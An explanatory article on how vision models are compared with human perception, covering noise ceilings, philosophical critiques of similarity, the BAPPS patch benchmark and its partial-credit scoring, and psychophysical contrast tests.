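# What perceptual and similarity benchmarks miss about the human alignment of vision models

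## What human alignment means for a vision model

In computer vision, human alignment is the agreement between a model's representations or responses and those of people. (In AI safety, the term instead means that a system follows human intentions.) Engineers want this agreement for practical reasons. A compression program, for example, should put its errors where viewers will not notice them. Psychologists and neuroscientists want it because a network that handled images as people do could serve as a working model of human vision. Much of the evidence comes from comparing a model's internal distances between images with people's judgments of which images are alike.

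### From images to distances

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, the image's embedding. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder gives a photograph of a tabby cat the embedding (2, 1, 2), a black cat (2, 2, 1) and a striped scarf (0, 0, 3). The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity:

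cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. All three lists in the example have length 3. For the two cats, the products are 4, 2 and 2, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. The similarity is 0.67 between the tabby and the scarf, and 0.33 between the black cat and the scarf. The cats are the most similar pair, so the scarf is the odd one out.

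Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, derived choices from a wide range of encoders in this way and counted how often they matched the image a person had picked as least like the other two. This method is zero-shot because it uses the embeddings unchanged. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can be tested more directly by asking it the question in words and comparing its answer with people's. That answer depends on all the processing between the image and the output text, so it need not follow the distances in any one layer.

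No model can match everyone's choices, because people disagree with one another. If three people in five choose the scarf and two choose the black cat, the best single answer agrees with 60 percent of them. Researchers therefore compare a model's score with the noise ceiling, which is the level of agreement among people. For the odd-one-out data, Muttenthaler and colleagues give a ceiling of 67.22 percent, based on 1,000 triplets with 25 responses each. Guessing gives 33 percent, so a model at 60 percent is most of the way from chance to the ceiling.

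The ceiling is itself an estimate. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, predicted each of 30 participants' answers from the majority vote of the other 29 and were right 67.8 percent of the time. Studies such as *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) treat such a figure as a lower bound and add an upper bound, which keeps each participant's own answers in the average that predicts them. Noise can inflate the upper bound. In the brain recordings of *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), it averaged 0.128 before any picture had appeared, when there was nothing to agree about, while the lower bound was 0.000.

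Lower estimates of the noise ceiling can also mislead. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, analysed four common estimators for brain data and found that existing methods put the ceiling too low, each in different settings. A model that reaches the estimated ceiling may therefore still have room to improve. A ceiling is also specific to the people who supplied the answers, as *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) notes about its own estimate. In that study, two raters of the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. The model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262 against a ceiling of 0.737, so disagreement among raters accounted for only part of the shortfall.

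### Three senses of "human-like"

Calling a vision model human-like can mean that it is as accurate as people, that it gives the same responses and makes the same errors, or that it represents images in the same way.

Of the three, accuracy is the least informative about the other two. When Muttenthaler and colleagues wrote, the best models had already, by some measures, overtaken the best individual people on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Yet across the models in their study, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.099 with agreement on human odd-one-out choices. Making the same errors as people is a stricter requirement than matching their accuracy. Two observers who each label 90 out of 100 photographs correctly may get the same ten wrong or ten different ones. Error consistency measures how much their mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies alone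 would predict.

When people call a vision model aligned with humans, most seem to mean that it represents images the same way people do. Nobody can observe human representations directly, so researchers infer them from brain recordings or from behaviour, such as similarity judgments and confusions. A score on a similarity test therefore measures responses, and any claim about representation is an inference from it.

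The example of the cats and the scarf shows how the inference can fail. If we triple the third number in every embedding, the similarity becomes 0.94 between the tabby and the scarf and 0.91 between the two cats, so the black cat becomes the odd one out. But if the network's next layer divides the third number by three before using it, every output, including the mistakes, stays the same even though the similarities between embeddings have changed.

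Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in two-layer linear networks, whose whole computation is two matrix multiplications. They derived equations for every setting of the weights that minimizes error on a task. In the general case, the hidden layer's representations can be arranged in almost any way. One of their example networks learned the positions of items in a hierarchy perfectly while its internal representations of the items traced the shape of an elephant. Nonlinear networks behaved the same way in simulations.

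This freedom has limits. When a network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, the training data determine its similarity structure. Braun and colleagues also found that networks must use task-specific representations to be robust to random changes in their weights, but not to be robust to noisy input or to generalise well. Shared behaviour is better evidence of shared representation than the elephant example suggests if brains and trained encoders are both under pressures of this kind, which is an empirical question.

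Similarity judgments constrain a model's internal distances in a way that labels cannot, so the tripled network would fail an odd-one-out test that the original passed. But the test may no longer tell the two networks apart if researchers fit a linear transformation of the embeddings to human choices before scoring, a step known as linear probing, because the fit can undo this kind of stretching. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to millions of human choices. Several came close to the noise ceiling, and no single model was significantly better than the rest.

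The method was then tested on choices whose source was known. One fitted model generated artificial choices, as noisy as human ones, and all 20 models were refitted from scratch to predict them. The model that generated the choices should have predicted them best. It did so less than 80 percent of the time with 4.2 million training triplets, and less than half the time with 100,000. One encoder, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly came first on choices that other models had generated. Less flexible fitting distinguished the models better but predicted human choices less accurately. The simulation was also easier than a real experiment, because the true source was always among the candidate models, whereas the human visual system is not.

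The vision models in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* predicted how people rated city scenes, but the best of them accounted for only 21 percent of the reliable variance in the distances between brain responses. The ratings themselves accounted for 1.3 percent, so a model could match them perfectly without matching those distances well.

### Similar in what respect?

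All of these tests assume that there is a fact about how alike two images are. The philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked this assumption in his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020). If two things are similar when they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, and if they must share all their properties, then nothing is similar to anything else. Goodman shows that counting shared properties fails too. If each property is treated as the class of things that have it, then any two things in a universe of n things belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so every pair is equally similar.

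The remaining option is to weigh properties by importance, which varies with the person and the occasion. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport check-in, a bystander may notice shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the owner cares about where the bag is going. Which bags are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them. Goodman concluded that "is similar to" works as "little more than a blank to be filled", and that filling the blank makes the word "similar" unnecessary, because saying that two bags are alike in being red is just saying that both are red.

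A distance must be symmetric (a is as far from b as b is from a). *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) found that people's similarity judgments often are not. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Across 21 pairs of countries, people also tended to rate the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round.

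The effect is not confined to countries. It appeared in ratings of geometric figures, and in errors when people had to say whether two briefly flashed letters were identical. Mistaken "same" responses ran at 17.1 percent when the standard letter contained the one under comparison, as E contains F, and at 12.4 percent in the opposite case. Tversky's explanation treats objects as sets of features:

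S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Shared features raise similarity, and features that only one object has lower it. The function f measures how salient the features are. When people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α exceeds β and a's distinctive features lower similarity more than b's do. Cosine similarity can't represent this asymmetry, because swapping x and y leaves the formula unchanged.

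The asymmetry is probably less damaging for vision benchmarks than it looks. Tversky expected symmetry when a question has no direction, as in "how similar are a and b to each other?", and the odd-one-out task has no direction either. Context is a more serious problem. Tversky showed people a neutral face and asked which of three others, two smiling and one frowning, was most like it. The frowning face received 44 percent of the choices. When a second frowning face replaced one of the smiling ones, the original frowning face fell to 12 percent and the remaining smiling face received 80 percent. An encoder that embeds each face separately cannot reproduce this reversal by picking the nearest face, because the distances from the neutral face to the original frowning face and the remaining smiling face are the same in both sets.

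Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, argued that similarity is flexible but still meaningful, because context and the act of comparison systematically determine the respects in which two things are compared. One of their experiments used ambiguous drawings, such as a figure that could be seen as having three or four prongs. Each participant saw this figure beside one with clearly three prongs or one with clearly four, and listed the pair's similarities and differences. Averaged across the ambiguous drawings, 15.75 descriptions matched the interpretation suggested by the neighbouring figure and 4.86 matched the other. Medin and colleagues suggest that people who are asked "how similar are X and Y?" in effect answer "how are X and Y similar?"

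They also answer the charge that similarity explains nothing. A similarity judgment usually combines many properties, and a theory can be right or wrong about how it combines them. That makes similarity a legitimate subject for psychology, but it gives less support for using similarity as a yardstick, because the judgment depends partly on the task. Medin and colleagues report that different measures of similarity agree only in part. In one experiment, ratings had a correlation of −0.588 with the time people took to tell two stimuli apart, much weaker than one would expect if both measured a single quantity plus some noise.

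*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this problem with the question of whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. In the paper's own test, people choose which of two distorted patches is closer to an original. The patches are 64 by 64 pixels, partly to reduce the influence of the objects in a scene. This choice of stimuli in effect specifies the respect in which people judge similarity, which Goodman's argument requires.

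### Four levels of representation

We can roughly fill that blank for any test by asking what the judgment depends on. One example is a judgment about a photograph of a mug on a kitchen table.

| Level | What the judgment depends on | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level | Contrast, blur, colour | Noticing that one print of the photograph is slightly blurred |
| Mid-level | Layout, shape, grouping | Seeing the mug as one object although a kettle hides part of it |
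| Semantic | Kinds of object | Putting the mug with a wine glass, as things to drink from |
| Cognitive | Learning, inference and reasoning from what is seen | Working out that the mug is too near the edge and may fall |

The levels are better for classifying tests than for classifying mental processes, because a single judgment can draw on several levels at once. Medin and colleagues warn against a sharp line between perceiving and thinking. They found that people comparing purely visual displays respond to abstract relations, such as the steady increase shared by a display whose elements grow darker and one whose elements grow larger. Still, the distinction between levels corresponds to a difference between layers in networks. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, the representations that best fit judgments of distorted images come from the middle layers of small networks, and those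 that best fit odd-one-out judgments of objects come from the final layers.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model that agrees with people on a similarity test will also resemble them at the other levels. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects also predict people's judgments of distorted patches, and they suggest that perceptual similarity is a consequence of representations tuned to important structure in the world. If so, agreement on blur and noise would be a sign of broader similarity. However, in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 69 behavioural and neural measures of likeness to human or primate vision across 80 models, and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. They suggest that alignment has many dimensions. If so, a high score at one level is weak evidence about the next,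 and the only way to find out whether a model learns, groups or reasons as people do is to test it on tasks that require those things.

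## Distorted image patches: the Berkeley-Adobe test and its partial-credit score

Researchers commonly test a model's low-level agreement with people on the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS), which Zhang and colleagues built for their 2018 study of deep networks. It holds about 484,000 human choices between distorted copies of small image patches. The test's design does not support the claim that a model matches human perception in general, though researchers often cite BAPPS scores as evidence for it.

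### How the test works

Each item starts with a 64-by-64-pixel patch cut from a photograph. Zhang and colleagues distort the patch in two ways and show a person the original with both copies. The person must say which copy is closer to the original. Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), because "neither" and "both" are not allowed. People took about three seconds per choice. Two people answered each training item and five answered each test item.

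Twenty of the distortions are ordinary image edits: changes of brightness or colour, added noise, blur, shifts and warps, and JPEG compression. Another 308 apply two of these edits in sequence. Others come from 96 small neural networks, each trained briefly to repair corrupted patches, and their failures resemble the artefacts of neural image processing. The rest come from real programs for enlarging images (super-resolution), inserting extra frames into video, deblurring video and colouring black-and-white pictures. The ordinary edits form one test set, the small networks' outputs a second, and the real programs' outputs four more. The headline BAPPS score is the average over all six.

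The range of possible images is easier to cover with small patches than with full images, although even a colour patch of this size consists of more than 12,000 numbers. Small patches also suit image-generating programs, which often learn from patch-level errors. Most importantly, they limit the influence of a scene's meaning. A patch from a kitchen photograph might contain part of a mug's rim and some tabletop, and a rater can compare the distorted copies without recognising the mug or the table.

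The raters worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, so nobody controlled their screens, lighting or viewing distance. To check attention, the test included some items with an obvious answer, and about 90 percent of the workers got at least 14 of 15 right. BAPPS is therefore broad but less precise than contrast detection tests, which vary one physical quantity at a time and can show more exactly where a model and a person differ.

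Zhang and colleagues worried that the 2AFC task is "cognitively penetrable", meaning that raters can consciously decide what to compare. One rater may care most about colour and another about sharpness, and neither is wrong. So they added a second task with a correct answer, based on the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change observers can detect. A person saw the original patch for one second, then a distorted copy for one second after a quarter-second gap, and said whether the two were the same. Each person judged 160 such pairs and 40 check pairs, 32 of which were identical. People answered "same" for 27.9 percent of the distorted pairs.

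A good distance should be small for the pairs that people confuse. To score a model, the researchers sort the pairs from smallest to largest distance and measure how reliably the confusable ones come first. Across a group of networks, JND scores correlated with 2AFC scores at 0.928.

That is reassuring, but it is only indirect evidence that the 2AFC raters all compared the patches in the same respect. The correlation is across networks, so it shows only that the two tasks favour the same networks when the distortions are the same.

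### From network layers to one distance

To predict the raters' choices, a model needs a distance between patches. Zhang and colleagues call theirs Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). It compares two patches at several layers of a network:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (yˡᵢⱼ − y₀ˡᵢⱼ) ‖²

Here x is the original patch and x₀ is a distorted copy. When a patch passes through a convolutional network, each layer l produces a grid of Hₗ by Wₗ positions. Each position has a list of numbers, one per channel, and each channel detects a local pattern such as an edge or a texture. The formula rescales each list to length 1, giving yˡᵢⱼ for the original at row i and column j, and y₀ˡᵢⱼ for the copy at the same position. It then takes the difference between the two lists and multiplies it entry by entry (⊙) by wₗ, which holds a weight for each channel. The double bars with the square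 add up the squared results. The formula averages these sums over positions and adds the averages across layers.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and at one position the original gives (0.6, 0.8) and the copy gives (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, which each square to 0.04. This position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 if both weights are 1, and 0.04 if the second weight is 0.

When all the weights are 1, the formula is another form of cosine similarity, because the squared distance between two lists scaled to length 1 is 2 − 2cos. In the example the cosine is 0.96, which again gives 0.08. The formula compares the images at every position of several layers, whereas the cats and scarf example in the previous section made a single comparison between two whole-image embeddings.

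The copy with the smaller distance counts as the model's choice. Researchers can use a pretrained network as it is, with all channel weights set to 1, or fit it to the human choices in the training set. The lightest fitting method keeps the network fixed and learns only the channel weights, 1,472 of them for the VGG network. Heavier methods retrain the whole network or train one from scratch. In all three methods, a small extra network turns the two distances into a predicted probability that a rater will pick one copy over the other, and training moves that probability towards the actual votes.

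The result is one number per pair of patches, so it doesn't show which aspect of the patches a rater compared. Three of the original LPIPS researchers have since returned to this problem in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026), which asked people to compare whole images in a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. LPIPS agreed with 46.2 percent of their choices, compared with 67.5 percent for the human consensus and 33.3 percent for chance.

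### Credit for a split vote

Because raters often disagree, BAPPS uses partial credit rather than an answer key. A model's score on each comparison is the fraction of raters who made the same choice. If four of five raters pick the left copy, a model that picks it earns 0.8 and a model that picks the right copy earns 0.2. The average score over the test is the probability that a randomly chosen rater agrees with the model.

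To put people on the same scale, Zhang and colleagues imagine a person who answers at random in the same proportions as the raters. If a fraction p of the raters chose the left copy, this person chooses left with probability p, and then earns p. Otherwise the person chooses right and earns 1 − p. The expected score is therefore

p² + (1 − p)²

For a split of four to one, that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

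| Votes of the five raters | Model sides with majority | Model sides with minority | Human score by the formula | Chance that two different raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

A model that always sides with the majority beats the human score on every item where the raters disagree. A model can therefore score higher than the human average over the six test sets, which is 73.9 percent. Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, list the score that always siding with the majority would get on each set, and these scores average 80.1 percent. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, call 73.9 percent the human upper bound, but the best simulated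 model in the same paper scores about 80 percent.

The formula also overstates the human score, as the last column of the table shows, because it lets the imagined person agree with their own vote. When five raters split four to one, the formula gives 0.68, but only six of the ten pairs of raters agree, which gives 0.60. The effect is largest where the votes are mostly noise. If all five raters tossed coins, the formula would still give them an average of 60 percent, and a model that matched every majority would score 69 percent, although two coin-tossers agree only half the time.

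Removing this self-agreement lowers the human average from 73.9 to about 67.4 percent. In the 2018 results, AlexNet, an early image classifier, scored 68.9 with no fitting to human choices, so it agreed with a random rater slightly more often than a second rater did. A model can do this without seeing better than people do, because any one person's answers include lapses and personal preferences, which a model that follows the general tendency avoids. The best possible score is known only to lie between 70.2, which a fitted network reached, and 80.1, which is too high because the majority among five raters is sometimes due to chance.

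The table below compares scores from Zhang and colleagues with the human references. The pixel difference is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. SSIM and FSIM are older hand-designed formulas for comparing local image structure.

| | Two sets of synthetic distortions | Four sets from real programs | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
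| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| FSIM | 70.0 | 60.6 | 63.8 |
| Untrained network | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| VGG | 75.7 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| AlexNet | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet design, trained from scratch on human choices) | 80.2 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| Two different raters | 78.3 | 61.9 | 67.4 |
| Human score by the formula | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| Always with the majority | 87.2 | 76.6 | 80.1 |

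Guessing scores 50, and the best network not fitted to human choices scores less than six points higher than subtracting pixels. So a gap of one or two points between models, which would matter little on most tests, is a substantial part of the usable range here.

The table also shows why the literature contains a second human ceiling of about 83 percent. In the appendix to the 2018 paper, people score 80.8 on ordinary edits and 84.4 on distortions from small networks, for an average of 82.6. The 73.9 figure includes the four sets from real programs, where people agree much less. *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues, 2022) labels both numbers clearly, but a reader who sees only one can easily compare it with the wrong model score. For example, a fully retrained VGG scored 81.4 on the synthetic distortions, which is just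 below the matching ceiling of 82.6 but would look far above human level next to 73.9.

The low agreement on real programs is a weakness because Zhang and colleagues regard those programs as the true test of a metric. On deblurred video, two raters agree about 59 percent of the time, only nine points above chance. The sets also differ in how well they separate models. SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, beats the pixel difference by 73.3 to 59.9 on ordinary edits but only by 63.6 to 63.5 on colouring. Much of a network's advantage in the six-set average therefore comes from the ordinary edits.

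### Better classifiers, lower scores

Zhang and colleagues concluded that "a good feature is a good feature", meaning that features which help a network with one visual task should also help with others and predict what people find similar. To support this, they compared AlexNet-type networks trained on different tasks. The networks' BAPPS scores had a correlation of 0.640 with their accuracy at classifying objects in photographs and 0.363 with their accuracy at locating them. The second correlation is not much weaker than the one between the two object tasks, which was 0.429.

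These correlations only weakly support the thesis. A correlation of 0.363 leaves about 87 percent of the variance unexplained, and the networks all used the same old design. The correlations also don't show whether the trend would continue as classifiers improved.

Kumar and colleagues found that the relationship between ImageNet accuracy and BAPPS score reverses. They studied 722 networks trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels to match the patches. The networks differed in design, depth, width, length of training and several other settings. As accuracy rose from a very low level, BAPPS scores rose too. They peaked among networks that classified only 20 to 40 percent of the photographs correctly, then fell as accuracy increased further.

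Beyond a certain depth, more accurate networks tended to score lower on BAPPS. With standard training, an 18-layer ResNet classified 52.0 percent of the photographs correctly and scored 68.5 on BAPPS. EfficientNet-B5, a larger and more modern network, reached 66.3 percent accuracy but scored 67.2. A six-layer ResNet had a higher BAPPS score than either, at 69.1, while shallower networks scored lower on both measures. Past the six-layer network, the correlation between accuracy and BAPPS score was −0.84.

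Training length had a similar effect. ResNets with 50 and 200 layers reached their best BAPPS scores within the first few passes through the training photographs. Stopping early raised the 200-layer network's score from 67.6 to 69.5. The highest score, 70.2, came from a briefly trained six-layer network whose features the researchers averaged over the patch before comparing them. That matches the score of the best LPIPS model of 2018, although this network had never trained on human similarity judgments.

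Kumar and colleagues did not find support for the obvious explanation, that a good classifier learns to ignore distortions because a blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog. Using items where all the raters agreed, they measured how much farther from the original a network placed the worse copy than the better one. This margin did not track BAPPS scores. As the 200-layer network trained, its score fell while the margin stayed roughly constant.

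Other explanations also failed, and the cause is still unknown. Comparing patches as wholes, instead of position by position, raised scores but left the pattern in place. The third of four stages gave the best score at every depth, but deeper networks scored worse even there, so unused features in an early layer don't explain the pattern. Training on fewer kinds of object narrowed the gap between the 6-layer and 200-layer networks without closing it. Networks with high scores relied more on fine detail, the opposite of what one hypothesis predicted.

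The reversal is small, since standard networks past the peak differ by only about two points. It is probably not noise, because the differences remained when Kumar and colleagues trained each standard network five times. They also found the reversal in both the synthetic distortions and the output of real programs when they analysed the two separately.

Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*, tested 14 publicly available networks at four layers each. They found no positive link between ImageNet accuracy and BAPPS score, though 14 networks were too few to show whether the score peaks at some level of accuracy. The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of network, so a model's BAPPS score can depend heavily on which layer the researcher uses.

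Vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another instead of scanning it with local filters, follow a similar trend. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, drew on a public collection of more than 50,000 of these networks, trained in different ways. They used another dataset, TID2013, which has 25 whole photographs, each distorted in 24 ways at five strengths, along with average human ratings. For each pair of original and distorted photographs, they measured the distance between the network's final outputs. They then checked whether the pairs ranked in the same order by distance as by human rating.

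Larger transformers agreed less with people, as did those trained more times on the same images. Using ten times as many different images made little difference when the total number shown, counting repeats, stayed fixed. Agreement also fell with stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image) and stronger regularisation (methods that discourage a network from memorising its training data).

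The augmentation result seems to revive the idea that networks learn to ignore distortions, because augmentation trains a network to give the same answer to altered copies of an image. The two studies may not conflict, because Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used only the final output, where learned indifference to distortion should be strongest, while Kumar and colleagues combined several layers. Either way, the finding concerns people's sensitivity to visible damage and gives no reason to think that larger transformers are less human-like about shapes or kinds of object.

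### What a good score requires

A high score may require neither a good classifier nor any knowledge of objects. In the 2018 results, networks trained without labels, for example by reassembling scrambled pictures or predicting some colour channels from others, scored between 67.2 and 68.4, about as well as the classifiers. A network whose filters came from grouping similar image patches, with no further training, scored 66.6.

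Severo and colleagues did away with the network and the training data altogether. Their metric, the Linear Autoregressive Similarity Index (LASI), borrows a step from a method of compressing images without loss. It moves through an image one pixel at a time and asks how well a simple weighted sum of nearby pixels predicts the next one. For each pixel i, it finds the list of 12 weights, w, that minimises

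Σⱼ 0.8^ℓ(i, j) (nⱼ · w − xⱼ)²

The sum runs over all pixels j that come before pixel i. The value of pixel j is xⱼ, and nⱼ lists the values of the 12 closest pixels that precede it. The product nⱼ · w is a prediction of xⱼ, and the bracket holds its error. The distance ℓ(i, j) counts the rows and columns between pixels i and j. Since 0.8 is raised to this distance, errors closer to pixel i count for more.

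The 12 weights are the embedding of pixel i. Neighbours that predict the pixel well, such as the one to the left in horizontal stripes or the one above in vertical stripes, tend to receive large weights. To compare two images, LASI measures the distance between their weights at each pixel and averages it over all pixels.

LASI averages 68.4 percent over the six sets, between VGG at 67.0 and AlexNet at 68.9. Its calculation uses only the two images being compared, so it cannot contain information about objects such as mugs or dogs, or about what photographs usually look like. Using more neighbours improved both its pixel predictions and its BAPPS score, whereas a classifier eventually does worse on BAPPS as it gets better at classification.

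LASI and LPIPS are not interchangeable despite their equal score. On JND items with ordinary edits, LASI scored 55.9 and uncalibrated network features scored 46.9, although the two were almost level on the corresponding 2AFC items. Severo and colleagues also looked for images on which each metric fails. They started from noisy copies of ten patches and altered them step by step, holding one metric's distance from the original fixed while pushing the other's up or down. This produced pairs of images that have the same LASI distance from the original even though one is visibly closer to it, and similar pairs for LPIPS. The evidence is informal because it comes from looking at a few examples, but it shows that two metrics can reach nearly the same score with quite different distances. Severo and colleagues also question whether BAPPS is a valid benchmark beyond small patches.

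A model can also score near the top of the usual range on BAPPS while treating a blank rectangle as a better match for a figure than the same figure moved sideways. Sjögren and colleagues made simple test images by hand, including five in which a figure on a plain background moves to a new place. They checked whether each metric rated the shifted version as closer to the original than six plain colours and one field of random pixels. Metrics that compare network features position by position failed on all five images, as did the pixel difference. This kind of feature metric scores 67 to 69 on BAPPS.

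Averaging each channel over the whole image, which discards position, solved all five cases. It also raised BAPPS scores to between 69.2 and 69.6, with most of the gain on ordinary edits, the set that includes shifts and warps. So BAPPS does penalise this flaw, but only by a point or two. Averaging also failed on most images in which the background changed colour or gained stains, but this barely affected its BAPPS scores. Five images per flaw is a small sample, and the images are much plainer than photographs.

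Geometric distortions may account for much of the networks' lead over the older formulas. Zhang and colleagues found that AlexNet's distances did about as well as FSIM on TID2013 but led by nine points on the ordinary edits in BAPPS. They suggest that the difference comes from the shifts and warps in BAPPS, which the older formulas were not designed to handle.

Some evidence points the other way. An untrained network scores only 64.3, so learning from images does help, and among the weakest classifiers, BAPPS score rises with accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues fitted channel weights to AlexNet, about 80 percent of the weights in the first layer went to zero, but only 28 percent of those in the fifth did. The fitted metric therefore depends heavily on later layers, whose features are more complex than edges.

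A network's BAPPS score most likely depends on its detectors for texture and local structure, which it can learn from object classification or other kinds of training, and only a little on its ability to recognise objects. Kumar and colleagues report that ResNets with 3 and 200 layers had similar BAPPS scores even though their ImageNet accuracies differed by 45 percentage points, so the score alone does not show which network recognises more objects.

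A metric that matches human choices better on distorted patches can match them less well on whole images. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested several metrics on both BAPPS and NIGHTS, which records human choices between whole images that differ in features such as pose, viewpoint and number of items. They treat each choice as a classification problem, so their percentages are not comparable with the partial-credit scores above. A version of LPIPS trained on BAPPS and hardened against deliberate pixel tampering scored 72.8% on BAPPS and 71.6% on NIGHTS. Versions of CLIP that were not fitted to human similarity judgments scored lower on BAPPS (65.6% to 69.1%) but much higher on NIGHTS (81.7% to 87.2%).

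The hardening may have reduced the LPIPS model's accuracy, and its network is far smaller than CLIP's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on patches. It does show that two models' ranking on distorted patches can reverse when people compare whole scenes. Training on whole-scene choices also seems to carry over only weakly to patches. DreamSim, a metric fitted to the NIGHTS choices, scored 96.2 on NIGHTS but only 73.1 on BAPPS, about the same as the patch-trained LPIPS.

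## Contrast detection and masking tests

BAPPS combines many kinds of distortion in one score. Psychophysics, which measures how perception changes as a physical stimulus changes, has narrower tests. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran nine of them on what they count as 45 models. Their results table lists 43 encoders and two references. The references are a raw-pixel comparison with no encoder and ColorVideoVDP, an image and video quality metric that explicitly models low-level human vision.

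### Detecting, masking and matching

Six of the tests concern detection. The usual stimulus is a Gabor patch, a set of stripes that fades at the edges into a plain grey background. At a contrast of 0.01, the brightest stripe is 1 percent brighter than the background and the darkest is 1 percent dimmer. The detection threshold is the lowest contrast at which people can see the stripes, and contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold.

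Sensitivity depends on how fine the stripes are, measured in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the visual field (about the width of a little finger at arm's length). The contrast sensitivity function is the curve that relates sensitivity to stripe width. People are most sensitive at 2 to 4 cycles per degree. Finer stripes are harder to see because the eye's optics blur them, and coarser ones because neighbouring nerve cells suppress one another (lateral inhibition). The other detection tests replace the stripes with noise, colour them red-green or yellow-violet, or vary the patch's brightness or size.

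Two tests concern masking, where one pattern (the mask) hides another (the target). For example, film grain that is obvious in a clear sky may be invisible on gravel. A very faint mask has little effect, but once the mask is clearly visible, the contrast people need to see the target rises with the contrast of the mask. However, a barely visible mask makes the target easier to see if both consist of stripes that line up.

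The last test is contrast matching, which mostly uses patterns well above threshold. An observer adjusts the contrast of one set of stripes until it looks equal to that of another set with a different width. At low contrast, very fine and very coarse stripes need extra contrast to look equal to medium ones. At high contrast, people set the physical contrasts nearly equal whatever the widths. This contrast constancy keeps a striped shirt looking much the same as its wearer walks away.

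### Turning an encoder into an observer

An encoder can't report what it sees, so a distance between embeddings has to stand in for a visible difference. Cai and colleagues give the encoder a plain grey image and the same image with a pattern added, or for masking, the mask alone and the mask with the target. They string all the features for each image into one long list and measure the angle between the two lists:

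S = (1/π) arccos( (F_T · F_R) / (‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖) )

F_T is the list for the test image and F_R is the list for the reference. The fraction is the cosine similarity from the first section. The two cats there scored 0.89, which makes S about 0.15. Identical images give an S of 0. Cai and colleagues tried other distances and kept this one because it agreed best with the human data, so the scores, if anything, overstate how well the encoders match human vision.

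The tests also require an assumed viewing distance, since an encoder has none. At the assumed 60 pixels per degree, each image covers 3.7 degrees. A different distance would shift the encoder's whole sensitivity curve towards finer or coarser stripes.

The human detection thresholds come from a formula that Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues fitted to measurements from 18 studies (*castleCSF*, 2024). For each detection test, Cai and colleagues take the human threshold at 20 points, such as 20 stripe widths, and multiply each by ten factors between 0.5 and 2 to get the test contrasts. If an encoder's sensitivity varies as people's does, a pattern at twice the human threshold should produce the same distance whether its stripes are fine or coarse. The score is the Spearman (rank-order) correlation between the factors and the encoder's distances, so a perfect score is 1. The masking tests use the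 same method, with thresholds from two earlier experiments.

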